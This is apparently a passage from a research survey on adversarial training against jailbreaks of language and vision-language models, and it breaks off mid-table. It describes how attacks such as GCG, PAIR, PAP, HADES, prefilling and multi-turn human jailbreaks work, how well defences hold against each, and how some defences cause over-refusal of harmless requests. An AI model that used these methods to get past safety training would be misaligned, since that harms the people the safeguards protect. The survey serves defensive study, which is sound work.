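*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik et al., 2025) gives two different budgets for the same counts of toxic replies. The main text reports 503 for CLIP, 299 for FARE and 422 for Sim-CLIP at 128/255, but the full tables in its appendix and in the 2026 paper list these counts at 64/255. A reader of the main text alone would conclude that FARE cuts toxic replies by 41% at 128/255, while both full tables show it doing worse than no defence at that budget. The 64/255 label is more likely to be right, since both full tables use it and the main text covers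 only one budget. But the 2026 table may have been copied from the earlier appendix, so the agreement may not be independent confirmation.

The two papers also conflict over which model produced some of the results. The 2026 paper reports 217, 272 and 271 toxic replies at the three budgets for a chatbot with its robust encoder but without the extra adversarial training. The 2025 paper reports the same numbers, in every category of toxicity, for a chatbot built around a different encoder, ViT-H. The two models' corruption scores are also identical. One of the labels must be wrong, or the authors must have carried over old results under a new name.

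The disputed row makes it unclear how much adversarial training of the chatbot adds once the encoder is robust. The best 2026 model's counts are 4% to 10% lower than that row's, which would suggest a small benefit. But if the row belongs to ViT-H, the two models differ in encoder as well as training, so the effect of training could be larger or smaller than that gap. The 2026 jailbreak table also leaves out ViT-G, whose counts were lower than the best 2026 model's at all three budgets. The larger robust encoders still did better than FARE, but a rerun is needed to establish the exact differences between them.

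### When the harmful content is readable

All the attacks described so far use gradients to search for a pattern of pixels. Hossain and Imteaj distinguish these optimised attacks from generated ones, in which the attacker creates an image with harmful content that a person could also recognise. They designed Sim-CLIP+ mainly against the optimised kind.

The HADES attack moves the harmful part of a request from the text into the image, as written words, and adds a generated picture that makes a harmful answer more likely. Malik and colleagues used a version that needs no access to the model's gradients. They tested 600 harmful instructions about violence, finance, privacy and animals, and another language model judged the replies. The table also shows how well each chatbot answered ordinary questions about text in photographs in a separate test from the same paper.

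| Encoder | Average HADES success | Accuracy on questions about text in images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62% | 44.1% |
| FARE | 56% | 33.4% |
| Sim-CLIP | 56% | 24.9% |
| ViT-G | 48% | 24.3% |
| ViT-H | 45% | 25.1% |

FARE lowers the success rate by about a tenth, whereas in the 40-prompt test at 16/255 it removed 83% of the harm that the attack caused. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Malik's team don't report how often the instructions succeed without the HADES images. If many succeed without the images, FARE removes more than a tenth of the harm that the images cause. Even with the best encoder, nearly half of the attempts succeed. For instructions about violence, the rate falls only from 77% with CLIP to 72% with FARE and 65% with the two larger encoders.

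Some of this reduction may come from poorer reading. A chatbot that can't make out the words in an image can't follow them, and all four robust encoders are worse than CLIP at questions about text. Reading can't be the whole explanation, since Sim-CLIP is about as bad at it as ViT-G and ViT-H but does no better than FARE against HADES. For the chatbots with the larger encoders, Malik and colleagues also trained the language side to work with the new encoder, whereas FARE is designed to slot into an existing LLaVA. That training could have changed how readily the model refuses, independently of the encoder.

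How well an encoder ranks against optimised images is also a poor guide to how well it ranks against HADES. At 64/255, the chatbot with ViT-G gave half as many toxic replies as the one with ViT-H, 137 against 272, but it was slightly more vulnerable to HADES. FARE did much better than Sim-CLIP on the toxic prompts at 64/255, but the two are level against HADES. Five encoders are too few to measure a correlation.

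The two kinds of attack may also converge as encoders become more robust. Wang and colleagues noticed that the images from their chosen-sentence attacks on Delta2-LLaVA at 16/255 seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing. The search adjusted pixels only to make the sentence more probable, as it did against ordinary CLIP, where the changes were much less noticeable. The observation rests on a few sample images, and they don't measure how often it happens or whether a person could read the full sentence.

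A plausible reason is that an ordinary encoder responds strongly to patterns that mean nothing to people, and these patterns are the easiest way to control the chatbot. Adversarial training removes many of these responses, so the attacker is mostly left with changes that the encoder is supposed to detect. If the attacker wants the chatbot to produce certain words, the obvious choice is to write those words in the image. A budget of 16/255 is enough to overlay any picture, including a picture of text, at about one sixteenth of full strength.

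This helps against a third-party attacker, who has to make the change more visible, giving the honest user a better chance of spotting it. On Delta2-LLaVA trained at 8/255, the attack rarely worked anyway. The training does much less to stop a malicious user, who can print the writing at full strength without any search.

More training of the same kind can't block written attacks without making the chatbot worse at its job, because people want chatbots to read signs, forms and screenshots. An encoder whose embedding didn't change when words appeared in the image would be unable to read them. Delta2-LLaVA trained at 8/255 still answers 38.9% of questions about text in images correctly, compared with 46.1% for ordinary LLaVA and 27.1% with FARE. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, training on images that contain written attacks. The chatbot would then have to learn which written words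 to act on, which depends on what is being requested rather than on how many pixels have changed.

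## Text attacks: when the kind of attack changes

With text, researchers can keep the attacker's goal fixed and change only the kind of attack. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) describes most jailbreaks as searches for an input that maximizes the probability of a harmful reply. The kinds of attack differ mostly in their perturbation sets, the changes to the input that each allows.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | What the attacker needs |
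|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | The request followed by random words and word fragments | Repeated attempts |
| Chosen tokens | The request followed by a short string that a search has picked | The model's gradients for GCG, only its outputs for BEAST |
| Embedding changes | The request with each token's embedding moved slightly | The model's weights, because no typed text produces these embeddings |
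| Rewriting | A fluent prompt that asks for the same thing in another way | Often just a chat window and a second language model |
| Conversation | Several messages, each of which may look harmless | A chat window and time |

Changes to embeddings usually have a size limit, like the ε for pixels, and attacks that add tokens have a limit on how many they can add. But a rewritten request may share no words with the original.

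### Classifiers trained against added tokens

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained models against one attack and tested them on others. They used two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Six of their seven tasks were classification: spotting spam, telling whether a film review is positive, two tasks built from people's preferences for helpful and harmless replies, checking whether two strings match, and comparing the lengths of two words. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For the seventh task, they gave Qwen2.5 harmful questions from StrongREJECT and counted those it refused without an attack but answered under one. They ran adversarial training and the transfer tests only on classifiers, so the transfer results cover wrong labels, not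 harmful text.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On the spam task, GCG was more successful against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Adversarial training helped at every size. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

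| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 10 tokens at the end | BEAST, 25 tokens at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and larger models gained less |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
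| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | Protection carried over reliably at no size |

BEAST is weaker than GCG, so the first two rows suggest that training on a strong attack protects against a weaker one much better than the reverse. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models gained more from random tokens because they started out failing almost every time, and simple lessons help at that stage. GCG still succeeded against them most of the time.

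Sceptics about transfer expect protection to survive a new search method but not a new perturbation set, and these results mostly fit that view. The attack at the start of the prompt differs from the training attack only in position, with the same search, goal and number of tokens. The models may have learned to discount the last few words of a text rather than to recognise adversarial tokens. That would explain why some protection survives at the 90% mark, but Howe and colleagues don't test it. They also ran the attack at the start with only one random seed because it takes much more compute, so small differences between model sizes on that attack mean little.

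### Training on embeddings instead of words

Searching for real text attacks during training is slow. R2D2, an early method that trains on GCG strings, takes about 26 minutes for one update of a 7-billion-parameter model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, cut this to 3.2 seconds by attacking the embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), moves each token's embedding by up to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, in whatever direction makes the harmful reply more probable. With $x$ as the harmful request, $h$ as the harmful reply, $r$ as a refusal and $\delta^*$ as the change to the embeddings, training then solves

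$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^*)\big],$$

which makes the harmful reply less probable and the refusal more probable. An extra term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Attackers can't type these altered embeddings, but training on them reduced the average success of real text attacks on every model tested. On Gemma and Zephyr, two small open models, it helped against GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts) and PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request). PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3-mini and Mistral. Fine-tuning Gemma with a related method but without embedding attacks did not make it any more robust, so the protection came from training on the attacks.

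Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that such protection can be narrow. Their training requests were mostly commands, and the resulting models tended to refuse commands. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely for one. It also refused a dangerous request phrased as a command but complied when the request was phrased politely.

Dékány and colleagues compared several ways of training the Zephyr model, using 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. PAP, one of the attacks they used, rewrites a request using a fixed list of persuasion strategies. The figures are attack success rates.

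| Training | Plain request | GCG | PAP | PAIR | At least one of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| GCG strings (R2D2) | 7.5% | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| PAP rewrites | 17.5% | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Embedding changes (CAT) | 2.5% | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Embedding changes around PAP rewrites (MixAT) | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Training on GCG strings stopped GCG completely, but PAP still succeeded 65% of the time. Training on PAP nearly stopped PAP, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. The attacker's goal was the same in every case, so changing the kind of attack was enough to remove most of the protection.

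The PAIR column is less reliable. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, whereas Dékány and colleagues got 7.5% and 42.5%. Both teams used Zephyr and 40 requests from the same benchmark, but they ranked the two defences in opposite order. The way researchers set up PAIR evidently affects the results as much as which defence they test.

Zephyr is also a poor model for measuring attack-caused harm. It complies with 85% of plain harmful requests, which leaves an attack little to add. Llama 3 8B complies with only 25%, so we can use it to calculate $T$, the share of attack-caused harm that a defence removes. TAP is another attack that repeatedly rewrites the request.

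| Test on Llama 3 8B | No defence | CAT | $T$ for CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Known jailbreaks written by people | 82.5% | 5% | 0.91 | 0% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 0.67 | 22.5% |
| PAP | 45% | 30% | −0.50 | 0% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70% | −0.65 | 2.5% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% | −1.11 | 2.5% |

Llama gives harmful replies to about 70% of requests rewritten by PAIR, with or without CAT. With CAT, it gives none when the requests are typed plainly. The attack therefore accounts for more of the total harm after CAT, which is why the values are negative. The totals are more informative here, because the negative values don't mean that CAT made Llama more dangerous.

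### Combining kinds of attack in training

MixAT rewrites a request with PAP and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewrite. Its perturbation set therefore covers a small region around each rewrite as well as the region around the plain request. When Dékány and colleagues instead trained on rewrites and embedding changes separately, at least one test attack succeeded for 22.5% of requests on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT.

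MixAT provides the best evidence so far for transfer between text attacks. PAP was the only rewriting method in its training, yet PAIR and TAP almost never succeeded against the trained models. The embedding changes that MixAT also trains on seem essential to this transfer. On Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, PAIR succeeded 92.5% of the time and TAP 80% after training on PAP rewrites alone, compared with 2.5% and 0% after MixAT. MixAT remained weakest against GCG. Adding some GCG strings to the training on Zephyr reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5%, but raised the estimated training cost from about $11 to $80.

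Some of MixAT's protection may come from refusing too much, since a model that refuses most requests that sound dangerous will also resist attacks it has never seen. On 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Zephyr complied with 98.8% before training and 74% after. Llama 3's compliance fell from 98% to 40%.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found an attack that gets past both CAT and MixAT. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any order, to write requests that would naturally come before a given harmful reply. These prompts read like ordinary language and often work on several models, whereas GCG strings mostly work on the model they were built for. They then trained on such prompts while perturbing the embeddings as CAT does, a method they called distributional adversarial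 training (DAT). They tested Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Many random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

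On Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, DAT brought the last column down to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT.

DAT is a clear improvement, but the 32% doesn't measure transfer because the same kind of generator wrote both the training and attack prompts, although the underlying requests came from different collections. On Llama 3, DAT did about as well as the older methods against GCG, PAIR and random variations, which it didn't train on. The fourth row repeats the earlier pattern, with training on diffusion-written prompts without embedding changes leaving random variations at 88%.

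Hu and colleagues think earlier methods searched thoroughly around each training prompt but had too few prompts. When they increased the number of diffusion-written prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, that attack's success fell from 54% to 22%. They also offer a theorem. Suppose the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generator's prompts differ from natural ones by at most $\tau$ on average, where the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities the two assign to any group of prompts. Then

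$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{natural}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{generated}}|\ \le\ 2M\tau,$$

where each $\mathcal{R}$ is the average loss when an attacker may also move the embeddings. The proof assumes a value for $\tau$, which is hard to measure for a real language model. The average is also a weak guarantee against misuse. If one natural phrasing in a thousand works, the average barely changes, but an attacker who tries thousands of phrasings will probably find it.

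### The cost of each kind of attack

A defence can still be worth having if it makes attacks require a lot of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the average computation per request that an attack has used by the time it has succeeded on half of the requests. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 HarmBench requests. The template attack disguises each request with one of eight ready-made templates. Computation is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations.

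| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase in cost | Success within ten steps, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% to 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99% to 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% to 94% |

Much of the 20-fold increase in compute for GCG comes from running a larger model, so it exaggerates how much more greater size protects against GCG than against templates. GCG tries 128 candidate strings on the target at every step, so with 14 times as many parameters, each step can take up to 14 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. A template attack runs the target only once per step, and its total includes a fixed-size judge model, so its compute grows less with the target's size. Success rates are a better guide to resistance, and they show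 that larger models have a real but smaller advantage against GCG. The difference hardly matters to a malicious user, because templates take less compute and work more often.

An attacker can also tune GCG strings on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. Strings from the smallest Qwen2.5 produced harmful replies to 15% of requests on Qwen3 8B. Further tuning helped little, so reuse saves computation but works on far fewer requests.

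Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3 4B with a version whose developers had given it extra safety training on natural-language attacks. PAIR's success rate within ten steps fell from 98% to 75%, and the success rate of templates fell from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the fluent attacks used in training and GCG's strings. That explains why the training wouldn't help against GCG, but not why it would make the model more vulnerable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that increasing robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. This could be an example in a language model, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

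Howe and colleagues compared the computation needed for attack and defence. When a developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training on the spam task, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep GCG's success rate at 2%. The attacker needed an even smaller increase when the attack differed from the one used in training. Larger models gave the developer a better starting point, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually require less computation than attack if this trend continues.

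### Conversations and repeated attempts

Most of these tests allow the attacker a single message per attempt. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) let experienced human attackers send multiple messages in a conversation. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes each and no access to the others' attempts. The researchers compared the human attackers with six automated single-message attacks, which were counted as succeeding on a request if any of the six worked. All the defences protected versions of Llama 3 8B.

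| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | People in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| RR, which alters the model's internal activations | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training, which attacks those activations during training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA, which supervises the model's output | 68.3% | 87.9% |

People also broke a fourth defence, CYGNET, on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but Li, Han and colleagues couldn't rerun those attacks and advise against comparing the two figures directly. People found CYGNET easier to break than RR, although it had looked safer against automated attacks.

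The gap is large, but we can't attribute all of it to conversation, because the human attackers were also more inventive than the programs and several of them could work on one request. *MultiBreak* (2026) makes a closer comparison. It uses single messages and conversations, both written automatically, for the same harmful goals, and the conversations exposed more failures. But it groups the goals by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which may favour conversation.

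*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) studies repeated attacks by language models. Each of its 21 scenarios gives an assistant a task, such as reviewing a paper or helping with code, and lets the attacker control part of what the assistant reads. The attacker tries to make the assistant reveal protected information or make a forbidden decision, so the results don't measure whether the assistant gives harmful advice. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds.

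| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 broken | GPT-5.4 broken | Gemini 2.5 Pro broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after the first round would make all three models look almost perfect. The rates at round 15 aren't upper limits, because they were still rising.

Each round is a new conversation for the defender, which has no memory of earlier rounds, but the attacker sees its earlier attempts and the replies. That information matters more than the number of attempts. In three scenarios, attackers who could see it won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who couldn't won none, although both had 15 attempts.

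Giving the defender a memory cut an Opus attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% when the attacker's instructions stayed the same, and to 14.8% when they also took the memory into account. This seems to conflict with the human tests, where attackers did well against models that could see the whole conversation. Memory may help a defender notice that someone keeps asking for the same thing, but it also lets a skilled attacker build on the model's earlier answers. The memory test covered only 54 contests per condition, and a person might have used the remembered conversation better than Opus did.

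A written instruction, like adversarial training, protected the models against some attacks but not others. Jain and colleagues told the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. In two scenarios, the number of successful attacks that faked authority fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In a scenario where the attacker tried to extract another user's password, the number of successful attacks stayed at 18 in 45.

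## Whether training against harmful output generalises better

TeCoA doesn't train against harmful replies, so any protection against them is a side effect. A developer could instead train a chatbot to withstand attacks that try to produce harmful replies. If earlier defences were narrow because of their training objective, this should protect against a wider range of attacks. The objective can't be the whole explanation, though, because R2D2 was already trained against harmful replies, using GCG strings, and PAP's persuasive rewrites still succeeded against it 65% of the time. A fair test has to change only the training objective.

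### Attacking the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training makes such a test possible. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces numbers, called activations, for every token. Continuous embedding training perturbs the numbers that enter the first layer, whereas latent training perturbs the activations of deeper layers. Those activations represent more abstract features of the text, so differently worded attacks may produce similar activations in the deeper layers.

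Let $f$ be the layers before the perturbation and $g$ the layers after it. For a harmful request $x$, let $r$ be a refusal and $h$ a harmful reply. The loss $L$ is large when the model gives a reply a low probability. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\ r_i\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

where an attacker chooses each change $\delta_i$ in one of two ways.

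| Form | Attacker's objective | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | $\max_{\delta}\ L(g(f(x)+\delta),\ r)$ | An example of the right reply |
| Targeted | $\min_{\delta}\ L(g(f(x)+\delta),\ h)$ | An example of the harmful reply |

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the untargeted form because it doesn't require the developer to know what the failure will look like. They tested it on kinds of attack left out of training and on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In the journal version, Casper et al. (2025) report that latent adversarial training usually gave better robustness to new attacks and better performance on clean data than ordinary adversarial training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*,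 Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the targeted form for cases where the developer knows which behaviour to prevent.

An invented example shows why the choice could matter. Suppose an attacker can make either of two changes to the activations.

| Change | Refusal | Harmful reply | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| A | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |

Suppose attack A makes the model produce nonsense and attack B makes it give a harmful reply. An untargeted attacker picks A, because A makes a refusal least likely. Training then teaches the model not to produce nonsense, but B may still work. A targeted attacker picks B, so training addresses the harmful reply first.

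If training were perfect, both forms would protect equally well against harmful replies. A model that refused after every allowed change would never give a harmful reply, just as a classifier that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one. In practice, the search finds only some of the damaging changes and training only partly protects against them, so the protection depends on which changes the attacker looks for.

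### The same training with two different attackers

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two forms on Llama 3 8B. They trained both versions on harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The training also limited how far the model's answers to ordinary conversations could drift. They used none of the test attacks in training. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. AutoPrompt, like GCG, uses gradients to search for tokens. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, then adds a GCG string. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over three training runs for each defence.

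| Attack | No defence | Refusal training alone | With untargeted latent attacks | With targeted latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |

The targeted form did at least as well as the untargeted form on every attack. The gap is largest for prefilling, where $T$, the share of attack-caused harm that the defence removes, is 0.83 for the targeted form and 0.07 for the untargeted one. For GCG the values are 0.92 and 0.32. The untargeted form did worse than plain refusal training against both attacks. A prefilled reply starts the model past the point where it would normally refuse, and an attacker that only makes refusals less likely may rarely produce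 that situation in training.

This is good evidence that the objective affects how widely protection transfers. However, the experiment only compares two attackers within safety training, and the untargeted version also learned to refuse harmful requests. A defence like TeCoA, which never trains on a harmful request, differs more from either version than they do from each other. The targeted version also reduced general knowledge slightly more. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 63.8% before training to 63.6% with the untargeted version and 61.3% with the targeted one.

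The PAIR result depends heavily on the judge. With the StrongREJECT judge, which the table uses, PAIR barely increased harm on the undefended model. With HarmBench's judge, PAIR succeeded 54.0% of the time on that model and 9.3% after targeted training. Sheshadri and colleagues scored the untargeted version only with StrongREJECT, so the PAIR results are of little use for comparing targeted and untargeted training. They also estimate that in some cases most of the replies StrongREJECT marked as harmful were false positives.

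### R2D2 and circuit breakers

R2D2 was an earlier attempt to train directly against harmful replies. The *HarmBench* paper (2024) introduced it and also tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. In R2D2, the developer runs GCG during training, adds the strings it finds to harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse the modified requests. The paper reported that R2D2 made models more robust to GCG than any other defence at the time.

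Sheshadri and colleagues compared R2D2 with three other defences on Llama 2 7B, which refused every plain request before training. The success rates used to calculate these values of $T$ come from HarmBench's judge.

| Attack | Success without a defence | $T$, refusal training alone | $T$, R2D2 | $T$, embedding attacks | $T$, embedding and targeted latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 41.7% | −0.06 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
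| AutoPrompt | 22.9% | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Prefilling | 59.4% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

R2D2's protection carried over almost completely to AutoPrompt, which also searches for tokens, but it removed only about half of the harm that PAIR caused. Targeted latent training removed 88% of that harm, even though it trained on no rewritten prompts and used less than a seven-hundredth of R2D2's computation. Both defences train the model to refuse instead of giving a harmful reply, so this difference must come mostly from the kind of perturbation each one trains on. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* later reported a 100% success rate against R2D2 with a different attack.

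*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduces circuit breakers, which are meant to stop harmful output without training the model on attacks. The main version, representation rerouting, trains the model so that its activations while writing harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. The training also keeps activations on ordinary text and refusals close to what they were. If an attacker gets past the refusal, the model should then be unable to continue coherently. The paper also tests a simpler alternative, which monitors the activations for signs of harm without changing them and stops the reply if it finds any.

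Representation rerouting should generalise well, since different jailbreaks that produce the same harmful text would have to pass through similar activations. Its developers claimed high robustness even to embedding attacks of unlimited size, but Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the models every time with a modified embedding attack. In tests by Li, Han and colleagues, who call the defence RR, it protected well against automated attacks but much less against people in conversation.

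### Training without harmful examples

If protection generalises because the training is harm-directed, a defence that never mentions harmful requests should do worse. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested such a defence by applying latent adversarial training to 66 short statements from personality questionnaires and similar material. The model learned to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which were about traits such as malice. During training, an attacker perturbed the model's activations to cause the opposite answer. The table compares this defence with targeted latent training on thousands of harmful requests.

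| Attack | Llama 3: none | Llama 3: harm-directed | Llama 3: personality | Llama 2: none | Llama 2: harm-directed | Llama 2: personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17% | 0% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| GCG | 27% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 34% |
| PAIR | 25% | 2% | 3% | 15% | 0% | 11% |
| TAP | 26% | 6% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 20% |

The personality statements worked almost as well as harmful requests on Llama 3 but did very little on Llama 2. A version tuned to put robustness first reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to 16%, but the model then answered only 60% of harmless requests, down from 78%.

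The content of the statements mattered on Llama 3. When Le and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with the bad traits, TAP's success rose to 38%. Perturbing the activations is therefore unlikely to explain the protection by itself. Both models had also had ordinary safety training, and Llama 3 already refused 83% of the plain requests. The personality training may have strengthened refusals the model had already learned, in which case harmful examples were still necessary earlier.

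Le and colleagues say their method generalises better to unseen harms, citing a fall in the average failure rate from 6.9% to 2.6% on six other collections of harmful requests. That comparison is only with the untrained model, so it shows that the protection transfers, but not that it transfers better than harm-directed training would. A follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), reports near-zero attack success on three model families, using settings chosen on one of them. All three models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

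### Consistency training

Consistency training makes use of the fact that a model often refuses a harmful request when someone asks plainly. The developer pairs the plain request with a disguised version and trains the model to treat both in the same way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this:

- In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the plain request, then learns to give that same answer to the disguised one.
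- In activation consistency training (ACT), the model learns to produce the same activations for both requests, over the tokens that they share at the end.

ACT's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\ \big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{\text{original},t,l}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the plain request, $\tilde x$ the disguised one and $h_{t,l}$ the activations at token $t$ in layer $l$. It closely resembles FARE's loss, with a disguised prompt in place of an altered image.

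The training data came from HarmBench requests disguised with role-play, added text at the start or end, or a long list of harmless requests around the harmful one. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. They tested the models on jailbreaks of requests from ClearHarm, a separate collection, and on jailbreak attempts from WildguardTest. XSTest and WildJailbreak supply harmless requests that look harmful. They also compared both methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same pairs but explicitly makes the harmful reply less likely relative to the refusal. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off.

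| Training | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Jailbreak success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT cut jailbreak success by 62% to 96% on ClearHarm and by 57% to 82% on WildguardTest across all five models they tested. This is strong protection, but they don't separate the results for jailbreaks that the models saw in training from the results for those they didn't, so we can't tell how much of the protection transferred.

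Comparing DPO with BCT gives a second test of the objective, because both learn from the same requests but only DPO trains against the harmful reply. On WildguardTest, DPO did clearly better on two of the five models, clearly worse on two, and about the same on Gemini. Training against harmful replies therefore gave no consistent advantage, although it had helped a great deal when Sheshadri and colleagues added it to the latent attacker. Using harmful replies may matter more when searching for attacks than when correcting the model afterwards.

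ACT's weak results count against the view that stable internal representations protect against every goal. In a related experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, BCT made Gemma 3 4B's replies more consistent even though its activations for the two prompts moved further apart. A model can evidently learn to give the same reply without keeping its activations stable. The comparison is a little unfair to ACT, because ACT covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, and a jailbreak that adds text there leaves few shared tokens.

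Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that BCT memorises the wording of its training data because the target answers are fixed in advance. In their version, the model writes its own reply $y$ to the disguised request, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token. Training reduces the average of

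$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that each copy gives to the token. If the model gives an agreeable opening word a probability of 50% and the frozen copy gives it 1%, that word contributes a penalty of about 3.9. The model therefore gets corrections on the mistakes it currently makes.

They trained on 100 HarmBench requests disguised by PAIR and tested on 100 others. The new method and BCT both did too well against ready-made PAIR prompts for the test to distinguish them. They then trained an attacking model against each defended model and allowed it up to 40 tries at each of 83 requests. The paper's summary figures for BCT are inconsistent, so the table uses the paper's full results. The last column gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

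| Model | Attack success: untrained | BCT | On-policy | GPQA accuracy: untrained / BCT / on-policy |
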